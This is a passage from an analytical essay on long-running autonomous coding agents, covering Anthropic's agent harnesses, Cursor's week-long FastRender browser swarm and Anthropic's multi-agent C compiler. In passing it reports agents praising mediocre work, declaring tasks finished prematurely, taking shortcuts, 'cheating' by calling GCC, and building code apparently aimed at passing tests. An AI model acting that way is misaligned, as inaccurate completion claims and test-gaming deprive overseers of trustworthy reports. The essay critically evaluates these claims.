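Without the note, the next session would still have seen the reload fail, but it might have tried browser storage again. Leaving out the reload step would have been worse, because the agent would have marked the feature as passing when the message first appeared, and later sessions would have had little reason to check it again.

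The run therefore depends heavily on a list the model writes before any code exists. Prabaker and Wilson came to see this as a weakness of the design, because an initializer that specified hundreds of features could commit every later session to its mistakes.

### Separate planning, building and evaluating agents

Anthropic's next design used a separate evaluator to check the builder's work. Rajasekaran (2026) found in *Harness design for long-running application development* that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of itself.

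The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out most technical detail so that an early mistake doesn't spread through later work. The builder then works in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the builder and the evaluator exchange files until they agree on what the builder will make and how to test it. After the builder finishes, the evaluator clicks through the running application and can fail the sprint.

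Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent. Both used Opus 4.5 and received the same one-sentence request for a retro video game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor (for drawing characters and objects) and a play mode. Prabaker and Wilson said the three-agent run took about six hours and cost about $200. Anthropic said the harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, so the single agent must have cost less than $10.

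The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard when they appeared on the screen. In the three-agent version, the planner had expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and Rajasekaran could move a character and play. However, the character sank into a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way through a level.

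The comparison is weakened by a difference in budget, since the harness run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. With $200, the single agent could have made twenty attempts or kept testing and repairing its first one, but Anthropic reported no such run. The comparison also covered only one request, and the harness's designer judged the results. The logs are better evidence that the evaluator itself helped. It checked 27 criteria for the level editor alone and found specific bugs by using the program, including a faulty delete key.

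People had also put a lot of work into the evaluator before the run. Early versions found real problems but rated them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the logs, found judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. None of this was intervention during the run, but the result depended on it.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The new request, a music production program that runs in a browser, took about four hours and $124. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours without anyone dividing the job into features. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in a second round, that the record button recorded nothing. The finished program could arrange and mix a short song, though the music was poor and Claude couldn't hear it.

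Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the builder built an application with fewer features. Other supports are still being removed. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

### Whether a chain of short sessions counts

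A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that no agent did a long task. In the November harness, each session built one feature and checked it. If a feature takes a programmer an hour, building 200 of them shows only that the agent can do one-hour tasks, much as METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task. Dex, who likes the Ralph loop, describes its purpose in much the same way. The contradiction in Huntley's lexer specification also supports the sceptic. Finding it required connecting weeks of odd behaviour with one line in a document, and Huntley, rather than the agent, eventually made that connection.

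However, the features of a chat application depend on one another, unlike those mathematics problems. Searching old messages depends on how an earlier session stored them, and a badly designed database table in the tenth feature can cause problems in the hundredth. Two hundred programmers with an hour each could not build the application by all working at the same time, because they would have to take turns and understand what the others had done.

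Human projects work in much the same way. A programmer on a six-month project works a few hours at a time, forgets a good deal, and relies on tickets, notes and tests. If she leaves, a colleague takes over from what she wrote down. People still say that the team completed a six-month project. Anthropic compares its sessions to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

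The comparison to engineers working in shifts is fair only up to a point, because real engineers remember their earlier shifts. A programmer still knows why last month's design failed, even if she never wrote it down, while a new agent session has only the files. This makes it more impressive when a chain of sessions finishes a large project, but it also suggests that projects will go badly if they depend on knowledge nobody recorded.

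It also matters whether a person or the model divided the work. Huntley's script contains nothing specific to compilers, and Anthropic's harness has no built-in plan for a chat application. When a person supplies one sentence and the model writes the feature list, the model has divided the work, and that should count towards its ability. Huntley's specifications and his repeated changes to the prompt should count as human contributions. The same question applies to larger projects with many agents, such as Cursor's browser, which used planners and workers, and Anthropic's compiler, where agents used locks to claim tasks.

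The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is some evidence against the sceptic. If the harness had supplied all of the long-task ability, removing the sprints should have broken the run, but it didn't. This was a modest test, though, with two hours of building on a single project.

It seems most reasonable to count these successes in full as evidence about the day-long ceiling for work that divides cleanly and has good checks, and to count them much less where the hard part is finding the right division. The best sign of ability on that harder work would be an agent that discovers its plan is wrong and replaces it. Prabaker and Wilson saw something like this with Opus 4.6, when evaluators asked for a fresh start and the agents threw away substantial work that had stopped improving. Those restarts happened in runs of a few hours, on web applications. Three weeks into a project, an agent would have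 far more to throw away and would have to recognise the bad design from hundreds of notes by sessions that had each seen only a small part of the problem.

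## January 2026: Cursor's week-long web browser project

On 14 January 2026, Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer who ran the project, announced in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of Cursor's agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch. Lin also put the code online, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done for the long runs they announced in 2025. Outsiders could therefore read the code and try to build the browser, and they soon disagreed about what they found.

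To display a page, a browser parses its HTML, which holds the content and structure, into a tree of elements called the DOM. It then works out which of the page's CSS styling rules apply to each element, calculates where everything goes and paints the result. It also runs the page's JavaScript, which can change the page's content and appearance while someone is reading it. Public standards specify most of this behaviour in detail, and anyone can see roughly how well a browser works by looking at it. Lin gave both as reasons for choosing a browser in an interview with the blogger Simon Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

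### From one agent to many

FastRender, as Lin called the browser, began as a side project around November 2025. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recalls asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a browser engine without JavaScript, then telling it to "keep going" to see how far it would get. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, announced success far too early and got stuck on complicated details.

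Lin then had the agent map the dependencies between parts of the browser, and manually started separate agents on parts that could be built in parallel. This got more work done, but the results weren't much better. The agents couldn't communicate, and none of them could give feedback on the project as a whole.

He also switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 also planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, the version trained specifically for coding. Lin told Willison that many of the instructions were about how to operate inside a harness with no user to ask, rather than about code, and that the general models handled these better.

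With the new models, the harness could build a simple browser without JavaScript. Lin thought one agent would be far too slow to build a complete one, so the next question was whether ten times as much computing could produce ten times as much useful work. By then the side project had become official Cursor research.

### Finding a way to divide the work

The first multi-agent system gave all agents equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the system made each agent lock the file first, which kept the others out until it released the lock.

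Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without holding it. An agent could also fail while holding the lock. Even when locking worked, most agents spent most of their time waiting, and 20 agents did only as much work as one to three. Cursor tried removing the locks and rejecting an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but no agent took responsibility for the hard parts of the browser. The agents made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

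Cursor then gave the agents different roles. A planner set out the approach, and an executor was responsible for carrying it out and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round couldn't end until its slowest worker finished. If 49 workers finish in an hour and one takes six, the 49 sit idle for five hours. The plan was also fixed for the whole round, so agents taking a bad approach often couldn't change it until the next one.

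The next design merged the planner into the executor, which ran continuously and could revise its plan at any time. To keep it from drifting, Cursor had it rewrite its notes rather than add to them, use compaction, and regularly reconsider its assumptions. Cursor dropped the judge because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. But the executor began sleeping at random, stopped launching workers, wrote code itself and claimed that the work was finished. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs: planning, exploring, researching, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing code, editing, merging and deciding when to stop.

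In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When part of the project is big enough to divide, the planner starts a subplanner for it, and the subplanner can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it writes a note describing what it did, what it found and any potential problems. The harness passes the note to the planner that requested the work, and the planner can then change its plans. Cursor also removed an integrator agent that had checked and merged everything, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

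Willison saw this arrangement working on 22 January, in a later run devoted to CSS. One planner was responsible for matching style rules to elements faster, and another for custom properties, which let a page define its own style variables. One worker was building a way for elements to share computed styles. After 46 hours, the display showed nine planners, 232 finished tasks and 111 in progress. It also showed about 514 million tokens, probably of model output, which averages roughly 1.5 million per finished or ongoing task. Token counts are a poor guide to task length, but the planners don't seem to have divided the work into one-line edits.

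Lin's two accounts leave it unclear which design produced the browser. In the January post, a judge ended each cycle and the next one started fresh. The post described waking planners when their tasks finished as a future improvement. According to the February post, Cursor dropped the judge before arriving at the final design, in which planners received notes from finished workers. Cursor may have changed the system between the posts, or Lin may have simplified its history in one of them. If the January description is right, the week was a series of shorter rounds, each starting fresh.

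### How large the run was

Published figures for the amount of code differ widely. Lin's announcement reported over a million lines in 1,000 files. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, reported more than three million lines across thousands of files in an X post that a reader copied into a Hacker News thread started by pavlov. Jordan Topoleski of Cursor told R&D World it was 1.3 million lines in six days, and Willison later put the total at about 1.6 million.

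The gap between "over a million" and three million needs explaining, even though both figures could be true. The code kept growing after the announcement, and some counts may include tests or copies of other people's libraries. Neither Lin nor Truell explained how they counted.

As with the chat application, the line count is a poor measure of what the project achieved. One reader counted more than 300,000 lines in Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started, excluding its tests and the separate libraries it relies on. FastRender had several times as many lines, but Servo displayed Google's home page better. Another reader found that FastRender defined the same alignment type in two files.

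The numbers of agents are easier to reconcile. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with around 300 on each machine, so "hundreds" fits one machine and 2,000 would need about seven. Cursor had split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and machine, so people seem to have made at least the first division of the project before the planners divided it further.

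Lin wrote that the swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, although he said "thousands" in the interview. A constant 1,000 an hour would add up to 168,000 in a week. The public project had nearly 30,000, an average of at most about 180 an hour over that week. Either the peak was brief or many commits never reached the public copy.

If 2,000 agents had worked all 168 hours of the week, they would have put in 336,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 168 people work in a year. This is an upper bound, and probably far above the actual total, because 2,000 was the peak number of agents, not the average. Lin reported ten million tool calls for the week, which over 336,000 agent-hours would be only one call every two minutes per agent. At one call every 20 seconds, ten million calls would take about 56,000 agent-hours, a sixth of the upper bound.

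Much of the agents' running time was also unproductive. Hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program at once, and the machines' disks couldn't keep up. In a later run, with the program split into many small packages, the agents worked several times faster, which suggests they had spent a lot of the earlier run waiting. Agents also repaired each other's mistakes and sometimes rewrote the same code.

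### Whether the run needed people

The phrase "without any human intervention" comes from *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article about Truell's post. Truell had written that the browser "ran uninterrupted for one week". According to Lin, the system needed no intervention once it had started. He told Willison that the harness gives people no way to steer a run and that they can only stop it.

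The claim is therefore plausible for the week itself. But Lin wrote that the system made the "vast majority" of the commits, so people may have made some, and he didn't say what those were.

Between runs, people redesigned the harness several times after reading its logs, and they rewrote the instructions when the results disappointed them. An early instruction to implement the web standards led agents deep into features that few pages use. The instructions also didn't mention speed, which Cursor had taken for granted, so it added explicit speed requirements and time limits. Agents often didn't notice when their code leaked memory or froze, so Cursor had to give them tools to control runaway programs. Planners created few tasks when told to create "many tasks" but were much more ambitious when told to create 20 to 100.

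A new run could not always build on the previous one. The first version of the browser, without JavaScript, had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blamed the original specification and found that agents would follow bad instructions to the end. An agent working unsupervised on a long project would need to notice when its work was going wrong and start again with better instructions, as Cursor did here. Lin didn't report how many runs Cursor stopped or discarded.

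The week without intervention is good evidence that a swarm can keep working for that long. It is much weaker evidence that someone could ask for a browser, leave for a week and come back to one, because Cursor had spent the preceding weeks learning how to instruct the swarm.

The agents also had a lot to check their work against. The project included copies of the official web standards, and the code's comments often cite them. FastRender is written in Rust, whose compiler catches many mistakes before a program runs. In earlier stages, the agents took screenshots of their pages and compared them with reference images.

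### Whether the browser could be built

The first outsiders to try the code could not build it. On 16 January, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the compiler had stopped with 34 errors. The developer found no cleanly compiling commit among the 100 most recent. Cursor had merged recent changes despite failing automated checks, and the project had no build instructions.

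embedding-shapes suspected that the browser had never compiled at all, but a search of 100 commits can't show that. At the swarm's peak rate, 100 commits is six minutes of work, and at the average rate of 180 an hour it is a little over half an hour. In the Hacker News thread, another reader had pieced together from several discussions that the code compiled about an hour before Cursor's announcement and that later changes broke it. A developer called CanadaHonk got the published version running after two hours of fixing errors and bugs, though some pages reportedly took a minute to load.

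Lin explained that Cursor had deliberately let the agents commit broken code. When it required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole swarm, because agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. So Cursor allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin reported that the error rate stayed low and steady.

A steady error rate can still leave a program broken nearly all the time. If the code has three errors on average at any moment, and they come and go independently, the chance of finding none is e⁻³, or about 5%. The program would then fail to compile about 95% of the time. Lin's account therefore fits what embedding-shapes found. It also means someone has to stop and fix the errors before anyone can use the program. Lin later proposed having an agent do this regularly on a separate copy of the code, but Cursor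 announced the browser without making sure the public copy would build.

The public record supports these dates:

- **14 January:** Cursor announced the browser. The public code did not build when outsiders tried it.
- **16 January:** A new commit passed Rust's error check, as embedding-shapes confirmed in the Hacker News thread.
- **19 January:** By this date Cursor had added build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post that borrows Lin's title, followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own blog were readable, with obvious glitches.
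- **22 January:** Lin showed Willison the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but a little slow, and JavaScript was off.

It is less clear who repaired the code. Lin, writing on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, said he had merged a newer snapshot of the system's work, which fixed the build. When he repeated that the errors were resolved, a reader asked whether an agent had fixed them unprompted, an agent had fixed them on Lin's instructions, or a person had fixed them. Lin didn't answer there. Another reader found a repair that Cursor's agent seemed to have worked on, but that doesn't show who directed the work.

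Even the working version was far from a finished product. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Lin told Willison that Cursor was mainly studying how the harness behaved and had never meant the browser for real use.

### How much of it was new

Truell had also claimed that the rendering engine was "from-scratch" and listed six of its parts. nindalf found that several of the project's libraries came from Servo and concluded that FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps". The table compares Truell's list with what readers and Lin reported about the code.

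| Part | What was in the code |
|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo's parser, html5ever |
| CSS cascade (choosing which style rules win) | The agents' code, with Servo libraries for reading CSS and matching rules to elements |
| Layout | The agents' code for ordinary text, blocks and tables, and an existing library, Taffy, for flexbox and grid layouts |
| Text shaping (choosing and placing letter forms) | An existing library, HarfBuzz |
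| Painting | The agents' code on top of existing graphics libraries |
| JavaScript engine | An engine built on a copy of Lin's own parser, with an existing engine, QuickJS, also included |

Truell's claim was wrong about HTML parsing and text shaping, and only partly right about layout. Lin's list of what the agents had developed was more careful and left out HTML parsing. But nindalf was also wrong. Taffy's author confirmed in the discussion that FastRender used his library, but he thought the older layout methods were custom code, similar but not identical to Servo's.

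Some of these libraries are normal in a browser. Lin suggested that "from scratch" should allow anything the major browsers also borrow, such as HarfBuzz. Taffy is harder to defend, because layout is a large part of what a browser engine does. The agents had chosen Taffy themselves, and Lin admitted he had never told them which parts they had to write. An agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap while others worked on the JavaScript engine.

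Lin insisted that the JavaScript engine was custom, not QuickJS, but the agents built it from a parser he already had. Nobody outside Cursor could see it work. Readers who opened Acid3, a standard browser test, saw a message telling them to turn on JavaScript. Lin later explained that the agents had turned JavaScript off while the engine was unfinished.

In a later run, Cursor listed libraries that the agents must not use and had them split the program into many smaller packages. This left the code badly broken, and according to Lin the swarm got it working again within a few days. If so, this run is better evidence against the compounding-error argument than the original week-long run, because a single failure ends the task in Ord's half-life model, while these agents started with many failures and recovered.

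The compiler helped the agents by reporting each error, but it can't detect a bad design. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, looked at FastRender's rendering loop, which controls when a browser runs scripts, updates the layout and repaints. He found that it didn't follow the web standards and made no sense. He agreed that the agents had done more than connect libraries and hadn't copied an existing browser, but only because they had produced a "uniquely bad design" that he said could never support a real browser. He could easily navigate the code of Ladybird, another new browser he hadn't worked on, but not FastRender's.

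Terzian works on a rival engine and believes people should supervise agents closely, so he isn't neutral, but his criticism fits what Cursor found. A loop that does things in the wrong order can compile and display Wikipedia, then fail months later when someone adds a feature that depends on the order. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a related problem in which two planners in a swarm unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. By July, Lin judged that the browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

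The old swarm, which had run for a week on the browser, also did badly when Cursor asked it to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. It had SQLite's detailed documentation to work from, but in the run that used the model Grok 4.5, it spiralled out of control and Cursor had to pause it before its second hour.

### One person with one agent

Annoyed by the attention FastRender was getting, embedding-shapes ("embedding-shape" on Hacker News) decided to build a browser too. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC* lists the rules. The work could take three days in total and use no outside Rust libraries, only libraries that come with the operating system. The browser had to run on Windows, macOS and Linux, and display some real websites.

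The developer embedding-shapes built a browser by directing a single Codex agent running GPT-5.2, the model Cursor had also used. The browser has about 20,000 lines of code, roughly 14,000 for the engine and Linux support and 6,000 for Windows and macOS support. The developer said the agent had one file of requirements for the project and one of general instructions reused across projects.

Willison tried both browsers on his own blog. FastRender got most of the page right but repeated a closing quotation mark several times. The smaller browser, with about one-eightieth of the code, did at least as well on this page. Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that everything was in the right place and one image was missing.

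One page is a limited test, and FastRender was attempting far more, including a JavaScript engine. The smaller project is also weak evidence about autonomy, because a skilled developer was directing the agent. But it does suggest that the part of FastRender that visibly worked may have been a much smaller job than a full browser, which takes a team of engineers months or years. R&D World mentioned 29 months for the first version of Chrome, but such timelines don't establish that Cursor's agents did months of a team's work.

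A person without AI would still have needed 20 to 400 working days to write the one-person browser's 20,000 lines, at the 50 to 1,000 lines a day used earlier for the chat application. The smaller browser mainly casts doubt on whether the swarm was worth its cost. Willison had been excited by FastRender because it seemed to be the first thing that only thousands of agents could have built. After trying the smaller browser, he told Imustaskforhelp on Hacker News that he was still waiting for a compelling example of a swarm.

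### The move from Solid to React

Cursor's announcement also described a longer run on code that the company depended on. Over more than three weeks, agents converted Cursor's own codebase from Solid to React, two JavaScript frameworks for building user interfaces. The agents added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000.

The existing program gave the agents a clear target for how the new version should behave. But the change had to preserve the features customers used, including any that the tests missed. Lin's post now says the change passed Cursor's automated checks and early tests but still needs careful review. The first published version was more confident, stating that Cursor believed it could merge the change.

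At 400 changed lines an hour, one person would have needed about 1,150 hours, or more than half a working year, to review everything carefully. Cursor's engineers would presumably have kept changing the program in the meantime, so the converted version would have fallen further behind.

Seven months later, Cursor had more or less completed its move from Solid to React. Bytes' *Cursor dumps Solid, birthday ruined* (2026) reported in August that Lauren Tan, a Cursor engineer, had confirmed it. According to Import React's *cursor ditched solid for react and blamed the agents*, the window where Cursor's users work with agents was by then 99% React. Solid automatically tracks which parts of a page depend on which data, and Cursor had found that this made it easy to slow down a large program by accident. Agents were also bad at writing Solid, because their code tended to track things it didn't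 need to.

Neither newsletter connects the finished migration with the January run. Cursor may have reviewed the agents' change and merged it in pieces, or used it as a trial and redone the work. Lin described three projects in detail, and at the time of the announcement Cursor had merged only one of them into a product. In that smaller project, a long-running agent rewrote a video renderer in Rust and made it 25 times faster.

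## February 2026: Anthropic's two-week C compiler project

Three weeks after Cursor announced its browser, Anthropic reported on a project with far fewer agents and a much clearer definition of success. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published on 5 February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how he had used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler. Anthropic also released the compiler's code, with its full history, under the name CCC.

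### What a C compiler does

A processor can't run C directly, so a compiler translates each program into instructions the processor can run. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside comparison with the long-established compiler GCC, divides the job into four stages. A preprocessor pulls in shared files and expands abbreviations. The compiler proper translates the C code into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler turns the assembly language into binary code, and a linker joins the binary code from many files into one program. People often call all four stages together "the compiler", which causes some confusion about what Carlini's agents achieved, because they got much further with the compiler proper than with the assembler and linker.

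Writing a C compiler suits unattended agents because they can check almost all of their work themselves. A published standard defines what C programs mean, and large test suites of programs with known results already exist. For any other program, an agent can compile it with both the new compiler and GCC and check whether the two versions behave the same way. Nobody has to look at the output and judge it, whereas Cursor's engineers had to do that with web pages.

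Writing a C compiler is still hard. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, knows more about C compilers than most people, as Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler*. In a review with the same main title, Lattner (2026) explains that every layer of a compiler must preserve the meaning of the program, and that a single wrong step can silently break it. If a compiler treats a large positive number as negative, the translated program may run normally and print the wrong answer. A mistake of that size might make a browser misplace a picture or prevent an operating system from starting.

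### Sixteen agents and no planner

Carlini gave each agent its own container, an isolated environment with a separate copy of the code. A loop like Huntley's started a fresh session whenever the previous one ended. Carlini prompted each agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. One agent accidentally ended its loop by running a command that killed every copy of the program the loop ran in.

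Each agent chose its own task, usually whatever seemed the most obvious next step. No agent planned the project or gave orders to the others. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with a name such as "parse_if_statement" in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to pick a different task. After finishing a task, an agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the text file.

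Cursor had also tried locks, but its agents all had to wait for a single shared file. Anthropic's project used a separate file for each task, so an agent could claim work without making the others wait, which may be why such a simple scheme was enough. Anthropic's agents had no internet access and could communicate only through the project's files, where they kept progress notes and lists of failed approaches.

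The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents read two billion tokens, wrote 140 million and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust.

Sixteen agents running continuously for 14 days would total 5,376 agent-hours, so the average session lasted no more than about 2.7 hours. The time spent generating text was probably much shorter. An average session produced 70,000 tokens, which would take 23 minutes at 50 tokens a second. Either the agents spent most of their time waiting for tests, or the 16 didn't all run throughout. The agents also wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished compiler. At ten tokens a line, that is 140 times the length of the program, so most of it must have been reasoning, commands and code that later sessions replaced.

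The task length is harder to estimate, but it was clearly far more than a day. A programmer writing 50 to 1,000 lines a day, the range used earlier for the chat application, would need 100 to 2,000 working days to write 100,000 lines. Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group makes tools for testing compilers, thinks many programmers couldn't build one this capable in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on a program that only had to read and interpret C, and was still fixing bugs a year later.

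### What Carlini supplied

Carlini began with a short list of requirements for an optimising compiler. It had to be written from scratch without outside libraries, work like GCC, compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and support several families of processor. He also specified some of the internal design, including a standard intermediate form in which the program sets each variable only once, and left the details to the agents. According to Lattner, the first major commit laid out the compiler's basic architecture. A model therefore made the first division of the work, although it could draw on a well-known pattern.

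Most of Carlini's effort went into the agents' surroundings, and he kept changing these as the project went on:

- **Tests.** He found good test suites, wrote scripts for building real open-source programs, and watched for mistakes that the existing tests missed. When he saw one, he designed a new test for it.
- **Short output.** Thousands of lines of test results would fill an agent's context window. His tests printed a few lines and put the rest in a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could search for it.
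- **Fast samples.** Agents can't tell how much time has passed, and would happily run tests for hours. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample, so it could tell when a change had broken something, while different agents had different samples. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests.
- **A block on regressions.** Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added an automatic pipeline that tested new commits and enforced stricter rules to stop them from breaking existing code.
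- **Special roles.** He assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and others to make the compiler faster, make its output more efficient, criticise the design and maintain the documentation.

*CCC*, Anthropic's public description of the project, includes one paragraph written by a human. It states that a person wrote test cases but never worked interactively with Claude to debug the program or comment on the quality of its code. This claim is narrower than "no human intervention", because Carlini redirected the work several times with new tests and roles. He didn't report how many hours he spent on them.

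### How the Linux kernel stopped all 16 agents

While hundreds of tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work by each taking a different one. Once the main test suite reached a 99% pass rate, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

The agents couldn't divide up work on the kernel in the same way. It has thousands of files, but an agent that builds all of them with a faulty compiler learns only that the kernel doesn't work. According to Carlini, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so running sixteen agents was no better than running one.

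Carlini got them moving again with a new test program that used GCC as a trusted reference:

1. Choose a random small part of the kernel's files and compile those with the new compiler.
2. Compile all the others with GCC, then build and try the kernel.
3. If the kernel works, the new compiler handled its share correctly, and the agent can try different files.
4. If the kernel fails, recompile some of the suspect files with GCC and try again, until only the faulty ones remain.

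Suppose the compiler mistranslates 20 of the 2,844 C files that *CCC vs GCC* counted in one standard version of the kernel. A kernel built entirely with the new compiler contains all 20 faults, and every agent sees whichever one stops the kernel first. A random 5% of the files contains one fault on average, so agents with different samples will mostly run into different bugs. An agent that then halves its 142 suspect files after each build can find a single bad one in at most eight more builds.

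Halving can fail when two files work separately but not together, because both halves pass if each contains one of the files. For these cases, Carlini still needed delta debugging, which shrinks a failing combination step by step while checking that it still fails.

This was the most important human contribution to the project. The agents had shown that they could find and fix compiler bugs, but they hadn't found a way to divide the kernel's bugs among themselves before Carlini stepped in. They might have found one eventually, since comparison with a trusted version is a textbook technique, but he didn't report how long they had been stuck. The method also depended on GCC, which could already compile the whole kernel and whose output Carlini could swap in one file at a time. A team building a new kind of product has no finished version to use this way.

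### What the compiler could do

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It passed about 99% of the tests in most suites, including GCC's "torture test". It could also compile the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video program FFmpeg and the game Doom. The table compares the result with Carlini's requirements.

| Requirement | State at the announcement |
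|---|---|
| Compile the Linux kernel | Yes, with some help from GCC |
| Several processor families | Yes |
| No outside dependencies | Only Rust's standard library in the code, but GCC handled some stages |
| Compatible with GCC | Built many projects, but was not yet a full replacement |
| Optimising | Ran optimisations, but the resulting programs were slow |

The project used GCC in two places. On x86 computers, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's version worked in principle but took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler called GCC for this part. Carlini wrote that Claude "simply cheats here". ARM and RISC-V don't need this stage. The agents also started their own assembler and linker very late. Both were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration video used GCC's instead.

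Claude kept working on the compiler after the announcement. Anthropic's project page soon listed a built-in assembler and linker as the default and reported that PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests without any GCC tools. Claude wrote that page except for one paragraph, in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

*CCC vs GCC* tried to build the kernel with these newer parts on 8 February, using GCC only for the 16-bit code and the files already in assembly language. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 errors and produced no kernel, because CCC had generated faulty references between files. The failure shows that the parts Carlini had called buggy were not ready to build a kernel, even though Anthropic had made them the default. It doesn't contradict his result, which came from a different configuration.

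A simpler failure got far more attention. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "Hello, world" example in the instructions did not compile on a fresh copy of Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. The compiler looked for two standard files in the wrong places. The agents had presumably always worked on machines where the compiler could find those files, so their tests would not have exposed the mistake.

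### How slow its programs were

Carlini reported that programs compiled by CCC with all optimisations on ran less efficiently than programs compiled by GCC with all optimisations off. Outside measurements mostly support this, though the size of the gap varies greatly.

The most quoted figure, from *CCC vs GCC*, is that SQLite took 737 times as long to run a set of database operations when compiled with CCC as when compiled with GCC without optimisation (two hours and six minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds). A single query accounts for 98% of the CCC time. Without that query, the CCC version was roughly nine times slower.

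The tester attributed that query's slowness to inefficient use of memory, multiplied over about a billion passes through SQLite's main loop. This can't be the whole explanation, because GCC's version answered the query in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion passes. The two versions were probably not doing the same work. CCC may have mistranslated some shortcut in SQLite, leaving the answer correct but the search extremely slow. A test that checked only the answers would have missed such a bug.

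Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, tested the compiler on eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for comparing processors. Performance was more than 70% lower on average than with GCC, so the programs took over three times as long to run. One crashed every time on an Arm processor. In a counterexample to Carlini's general statement, Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found that a program that simulates a Turing machine ran 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version, though 2.76 times slower than its optimised one.

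Programs compiled with CCC run slowly mainly because it keeps moving values between registers, the processor's small set of very fast storage slots, and slower memory. A good compiler keeps the values a program is using in registers. CCC also accepts GCC's settings for different levels of optimisation but does the same thing at every level. The project's goal was an optimising compiler, so slow code is a failure. Carlini put one agent in charge of the compiled programs' efficiency, but none of the tests he described set a minimum speed for them.

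### Whether it had learned C or only the tests

Lattner called the project "real progress" and a milestone for the industry. He thought the code resembled a competent textbook compiler that a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept the design coherent across many connected parts, which earlier coding tools couldn't do. But he saw nothing new in the compiler, and several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests rather than solving problems generally. He expected it to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thought its public list of bugs confirmed this.

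*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), an outside test, found that CCC handled a wide range of C features correctly, including some difficult rules about decimal arithmetic and functions that take any number of arguments. But when both compilers were given six deliberately broken programs, GCC flagged all six and CCC flagged only two. CCC accepted, without warning, a program that passed three numbers to a function expecting two. Test suites and the Linux kernel consist mostly of valid programs, so agents working from them had little reason to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

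Regehr investigated the same concern with new, random C programs generated by his group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen. YARPGen can predict what each program should print, while Csmith needs a second compiler for comparison. Another user had posted an early trial in which CCC mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

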